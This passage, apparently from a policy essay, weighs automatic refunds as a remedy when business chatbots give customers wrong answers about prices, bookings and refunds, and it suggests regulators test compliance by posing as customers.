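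| Automatic refund | The business | Answers that software can check against a record | She gets $600 without complaining |

Automatic refunds seem the best of the three for mistakes about prices, bookings and refund rules. The law would need to limit them to what the customer had paid, so that nobody could collect a sum like the 100,000 yuan a chatbot promised Liang. They would not work for a doctor's question about two medicines or a taxpayer's question about a scholarship, because no booking record contains the right answer.

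A business would also have little reason to search for mistakes it would have to pay for. A regulator could test this by posing as an ordinary customer and asking the chatbot a few hundred questions, then checking whether the business had repaid the real customers who received the same wrong answers.
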